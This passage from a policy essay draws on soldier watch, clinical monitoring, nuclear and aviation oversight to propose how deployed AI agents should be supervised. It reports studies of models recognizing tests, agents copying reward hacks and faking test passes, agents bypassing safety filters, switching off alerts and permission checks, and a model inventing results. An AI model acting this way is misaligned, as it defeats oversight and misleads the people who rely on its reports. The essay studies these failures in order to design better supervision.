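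Elevated-risk status should still apply to each configured system. But when a provider learns of a fault in a model, it should notify every deployer of that version, and each deployer should treat the notice as an event trigger.

A soldier's conduct last month is evidence about the same soldier today, but a provider can replace an AI model overnight, and the old model's clean record is weak evidence about the new one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to detect changes in a model's tendencies. A deployer could use such a test after each update to decide how much of the old evidence to keep, but would still need to retest the refund limit.

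### A model does not recover by waiting

Payne and colleagues expect a unit watch to keep firearms away from a soldier early on, so that treatment and the unit's support have time to take effect. Many of the soldiers they describe are in a crisis over a marriage or a deployment, and such a crisis can pass within days.

A model with fixed weights has nothing comparable. If it mishandles one request in 1,000 today, it will do the same in two weeks unless someone changes the model or the system around it. The danger may grow in the meantime as attackers share a technique that works.

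For an AI system, the equivalent of treatment is repair. OpenAI paused the internal use of a new model built for long tasks after several incidents, then rebuilt its safeguards to check whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. It also turned the failures it had observed into tests, and found that a model that improved on them behaved more safely in real use. This is the company's own account, but it shows that the pause was useful because OpenAI spent the time changing the system.

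At each review, the named authority should therefore ask what has changed since the last one. If nobody has repaired the fault or collected new evidence, reaching the review date is not a reason to loosen supervision. Time helps when it produces evidence, as safe flying hours did for the Osprey's gears.

The Army's five-day limit is still useful because it forces a decision about a soldier who isn't improving. A deployer could set a similar limit on how long an agent with an unrepaired fault may stay on the same tier. If the fault wasn't repaired in time, the agent would move up a tier or lose the tool involved.

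### Harm that outruns a human check

Clinical supervision relies on staff having minutes to respond. A patient with a very high NEWS2 score should see a clinician within half an hour, and an observer at arm's length can physically stop a patient. An AI agent that takes one action per second takes 1,800 actions in that half hour. Patriot crews also had very little time to act when facing ballistic missiles.

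For fast systems, software has to respond first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring for the company's internal use of its models. The layers start with probes that read a model's internal activity and end with an automated investigation, after which people respond. This lets people spend their time on cases that need judgment, but they depend on the automated layers to pass those cases on.

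Deployers without such a system can instead slow the agent down to a speed at which people can keep up. Let *A* be the loss the deployer is willing to accept before someone intervenes, *t* the hours staff need to notice a fault and stop the agent, and *c* the cost of one wrong action. In the worst case every action is wrong, so the agent should take no more than

*A* / (*t* × *c*) actions per hour.

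The limit is 100 refunds an hour if the retailer accepts a loss of $2,000, its refunds are at most $40 each, and staff can stop the agent within half an hour. At night, when it might take three hours to reach anyone, the limit falls to 16. The retailer could raise the night limit by paying for a night shift. A cap does not help against an action that does all its harm at once, so the agent should need approval for such an action or not have the tool for it.

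### Systems that can recognize a test

NEWS2 is good at detecting deterioration in large part because a pulse or a temperature is hard to fake. Soldiers can hide suicidal thoughts. Most measurements of an AI system are observations of its behavior, which may change if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

Models are good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. All 12 scored well above chance, and the newest model from each of the leading developers did better than its predecessors. The benchmark measures only whether models recognize tests, not whether they then act differently.

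The evidence on whether models behave differently when observed is mixed. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which ten models followed rules more often when a cue suggested that someone might monitor their answers, though the size of the effect varied widely between models. The researchers had told the models about the monitoring, and a model that has to infer it from small clues may react less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites other research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did, but OpenAI researchers write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

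It is also hard to predict whether a test will make a model look better or worse than it is in use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, the opposite of the usual fear that a model will behave well in the test and badly afterward. What a model believed about the test seemed to matter more than whether it noticed it was being tested. Models that thought they had to resist malicious instructions often ignored legitimate warnings. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and a finding about one test and six models does not justify assuming that other tests also make models look worse than they are.

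Asking a model whether it suspects a test, or reading its reasoning for signs of suspicion, does not solve the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that, in six openly available models, an internal signal that separated tests from ordinary conversations hardly predicted whether a model would mention being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes British government tests in which one Claude model usually identified evaluations but rarely said so. Anthropic accepts that its models may understand how they are tested and monitored better than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a model because the model talked about being tested so often.

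This weakens the statistical case for a step down in supervision. A run of 299 trials without a failure puts the failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. But if the model recognizes four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those, only about 60 of the trials provide evidence about real use, where the failure rate could be as high as 5%. Nobody knows what proportion of tests a given model recognizes, so a deployer can't correct for the problem by running five times as many trials.

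It is better to test things that do not depend on the model's cooperation. The server's refund limit, for example, works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test. For decisions that a server cannot check, such as whether a photograph really shows damaged goods, the evidence should come from real cases. Clerks can recheck a random sample of completed refunds, and the agent cannot tell in advance which ones they will choose. A company might accept a failed test as grounds for tightening an agent's supervision, since it can reverse a needless restriction, but it should require evidence from real use before loosening supervision.

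### Watchers that pick up cheating

Unit watch relies on colleagues to look after a soldier, and they aren't always dependable. In the case Brown and Sheridan described, the watch broke down within two days. Suicide attempts can also cluster within a unit. Psychiatric News (2017) reported on a study in which soldiers were more likely to attempt suicide if others in their unit had done so in the past year. Their odds were 1.6 times as high after one attempt in the unit and 3.9 times as high after five or more. Soldiers may have influenced one another, or they may just have shared the same hardships.

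A commander can at least pick steady soldiers as observers. Companies increasingly use AI agents to work alongside other agents and check their output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides direct evidence on how such agents affect one another, from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. About four-fifths of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

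Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore either submitted code that failed the test or reported that the test was faulty. A cheating agent made the test pass, for example by writing code that recognized the test's input and returned the expected answer. In most team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had marked each piece as accepted or rejected.

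| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68%, compared with 96% without the line |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| In a large network, no cheating neighbor | 2% |
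| In a large network, at least one cheating neighbor | 44% |

The figures come from several experiments with somewhat different setups, so small differences between rows mean little.

Cheating could also start without a bad example. In new teams with an empty record, a third of the agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents given the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68. A company could cause the same problem with a carelessly worded rule about which work counts as finished.

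To test how far cheating would spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated reached 30% by the fourth round when the honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Vaid gave a second problem to 3,055 other agents, and all of them followed the rule.

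In a separate experiment, Vaid tested whether cheating carries over when an agent moves to a new problem in the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%. Restarting an agent may therefore remove a bad habit it picked up while working, which is the closest thing to recovery in these experiments, but it would not remove a fault in the model itself.

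Warnings worked much better before the automatic check had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. Agents often cited the acceptance as their reason. They may also have copied the cheat because it showed them the only code that worked, which would explain why so many used cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, where other agents could copy it. This suggests that AI agents can monitor other agents if the company keeps the two groups separate and hides rejected work from the agents being monitored. Vaid has not yet tested hiding rejected work, but recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and ensuring that warnings reach the team before any acceptance does.

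The experiments covered only programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This does not show that every Claude model would be a safe watcher. Vaid cites another study in which the older Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

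Using the same model to do the work and to review it adds a further risk. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behavior more leniently when told that Claude was responsible. The difference was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, and a deployer can avoid it by not telling the reviewer which model did the work.

### Who gains from a restriction

A commander usually wants the soldier to recover, because the unit then gets back both the soldier and the people who were keeping watch. Commanders who disagree with a clinician may well want more supervision. Payne and colleagues warn that leaders who don't understand a watch may press the clinic to hospitalize the soldier.

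A company under restriction has the opposite incentive. Its product earns less, and customers may leave before the restriction ends. The company is therefore under pressure to explain the problem away, which also happens in other industries. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, Arizona Public Service Company blamed isolated events and statistical flukes when inspections and performance data first indicated that its nuclear plant was getting worse. The regulator then sent more inspectors, who found several more of these supposedly isolated events, and the company replaced the plant's senior managers as the reactors' ratings fell.

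Companies restrict themselves when a fault threatens their own operations, as OpenAI did with the model it was using internally, but they have less reason to when the harm falls on strangers. The retailer will want to fix an agent that pays too many refunds, because it loses money. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds, the retailer saves money, and only customers have a reason to complain. A deployer's triggers should therefore include complaints and wrongful refusals, with limits at least as strict as those for wrongful payments.

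Outsiders could do some of the monitoring at companies that develop the strongest models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators work with developers to look for bad behavior during training, before release and in use. The research organization Transluce will try part of this in a six-week pilot at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work on site, review how well the company's internal tests capture behavior such as deception, and report their conclusions to the company and the public. Six weeks is enough to examine a set of tests but not to follow a model through months of use. The announced task is also to assess and report, so someone else would need the power to restrict a model.

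### Whom an expiry date protects

Restraint orders expire quickly to protect the patient's liberty and safety. An AI refund agent has no comparable liberty to lose, so letting restrictions on it expire as quickly would protect the seller at its customers' expense.

The same goes for the principle of using the least restrictive setting, which Payne and colleagues apply to soldiers. There is still good reason to prefer mild restrictions on an AI system, but for the sake of the people who depend on it. A hospital that uses a model to read scans could be harmed by a shutdown, while hardly anyone would be harmed if a shop's chatbot stopped telling jokes. The named authority should ask how each restriction would harm users and whether a narrower one would work as well.

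Companies need some protection from officials. A government could use an open-ended restriction to punish a company it dislikes, and a small provider might go out of business while it waits for an answer. A deadline for a reasoned decision, with a right of appeal, would address both problems without lifting the restriction on a dangerous system whenever a review is late.

The Army's sample forms prohibit measures that single out a soldier on watch in front of the unit, because shame can keep others from seeking help. Keeping a restriction on an AI product secret mainly protects sales. Other deployers of the same model and customers who rely on its answers need to know about the restriction. The public notice could leave out details of a flaw that attackers could still exploit.

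### What makes AI easier to supervise

In some ways a deployer has a much easier job than an Army unit. To keep alcohol and weapons from a soldier, people have to search a room and stay alert, and they have little control over a gun kept at home. A deployer can remove a tool from every copy of an agent at once, and nobody has to remember to enforce the rule.

Such a limit holds only if the agent cannot change it. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission controls in rare cases, and very rarely starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and the model was trying to finish a user's task, not pursuing an aim of its own. At a million outputs a day, a rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases. Infobae reports that an OpenAI agent switched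 off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them. Limits and alarms should therefore run on systems that the agent has no permission to alter.

Software also has the advantage that it can record every action as an agent takes it, whereas a nurse can sign for a ward check that never happened. Developers can sometimes examine what happens inside a model as well. In one of Anthropic's examples, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that one had won "in my runs", although it had no means of running the game. A tool that turns internal activity into text indicated that the model was making up the result. Doctors have no comparable way to check a patient's claim to feel fine. However, deployers usually can't examine a model's internal activity. Logs of customer conversations also contain private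 information, so deployers have to limit who can read them and how long they keep them.

Exact copies may be the greatest advantage, because they allow experiments that would be unethical or impossible with people. The Army has never found out whether unit watch works, partly because nobody can observe the same soldier both with and without a watch. The retailer could run two copies of its agent, identical except for one new restriction, on the same 10,000 recorded requests and count each copy's wrong refunds without paying any real ones. Vaid used the same approach to isolate the effect of a single label. The recordings must be convincing, however. Infobae notes that a model may recognize a simulation, even one based on real conversations, if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers. That is one reason OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of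 real use and audits that actively search for failures.

A deployer can also go back to an earlier version, which no doctor can do with a patient. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering. The critical forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that the model contributed to delusions and suicides even after the rollback. If that is right, the earlier version also had a serious fault, and the rollback removed only the most visible part of the problem. Rollback works when the old version was safe, someone has kept it, and it still runs with the current tools. It also can't retrieve money or data that has already left the company.

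### Would nuclear or aviation safety be a better model?

A strong objection to starting with soldiers and patients is that other industries have supervised dangerous machines for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used graded supervision for power reactors since 2000. It evaluates each reactor every quarter, using inspectors' findings and nearly two dozen indicators that the owners submit, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), a review by a group that opposes nuclear power. The NRC then places the reactor in one of five columns, which its *Reactor Oversight Process* sets out as follows, using "cornerstone" to mean one of the main areas of safety that the commission assesses.

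| Column | Name | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensee response | The owner; the NRC carries out its baseline inspections |
| 2 | Regulatory response | The NRC's regional office |
| 3 | Degraded performance | The NRC's regional office |
| 4 | Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | The NRC at agency level |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The NRC at agency level |

This regime has tiers fixed in advance and a set schedule, and more senior officials respond as performance gets worse. The NRC also publishes its yearly assessment letters and holds a public meeting at every plant (NRC, 2017). Unit watch lacks this openness, and adding it would improve the supervision of AI products.

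The commission also has a formal way to depart from its own rules. The rules called for moving the Perry plant from column 3 to column 4 because it had not fixed a problem with workers' radiation safety. The NRC kept the lighter measures because it saw no recent sign of significant trouble in other areas, and it scheduled another inspection for mid-2013. In November 2012, a senior official approved more oversight of the Palisades plant than the rules required because of concerns about the plant's safety culture. An AI regime will need such exceptions too, since no table of tiers fits every case. Requiring a written reason and a follow-up inspection makes it harder for a friendly official to grant them quietly.

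The nuclear model also has weaknesses. Reactors can spend a long time under extra supervision. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that Oconee Unit 1 in South Carolina was outside the lightest supervision column in 67.5% of the quarters of the program's first decade. This may be because regulators were careful or because repairs did not last, and it is impossible to tell which from the percentage alone. Owners also push for lighter inspection. Power Magazine reported that the industry wanted the NRC to cut its baseline inspection hours by 20%, and by at least 25% at plants with good records. AI companies would surely make similar requests.

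Scale and speed are the larger obstacles. The NRC oversees roughly a hundred reactors, which stay in one place and change slowly. There are far more deployed AI agents, and a provider can change the model that thousands of them run on overnight. If evaluations were quarterly, a new fault would appear an average of about 45 days before the next one. Regulators could inspect the few companies that develop the most capable models in this way, but they could not send inspectors to every retailer with a chatbot.

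Aviation regulation is a better guide for handling many copies of the same AI model. Regulators approve a type of aircraft and can order the same repair on every aircraft of that type, much as NAVAIR grounded all Ospreys after one crashed. A fault in a widely used model likewise calls for one finding and one order that applies to every deployer. This approach fits less well when the fault comes from a single company's prompts or tools, because other systems that use the model may be sound.

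Supervisors of people have more experience than inspectors of machines with subjects who may conceal a problem and colleagues who may make it worse. A gearbox or a reactor doesn't behave better because an inspector is present, or learn bad habits from the machine next to it. Hospitals also offer a model for response, with deadlines in minutes and a rule that a worried nurse can call for help even when the score is normal. The retailer could accept recall notices for its model, as an airline does, and keep a fixed table of tiers with written exceptions, as the NRC does. It could also let any clerk who distrusts a refund stop it and call the head of payments, as hospitals do with nurses who are worried about a patient.
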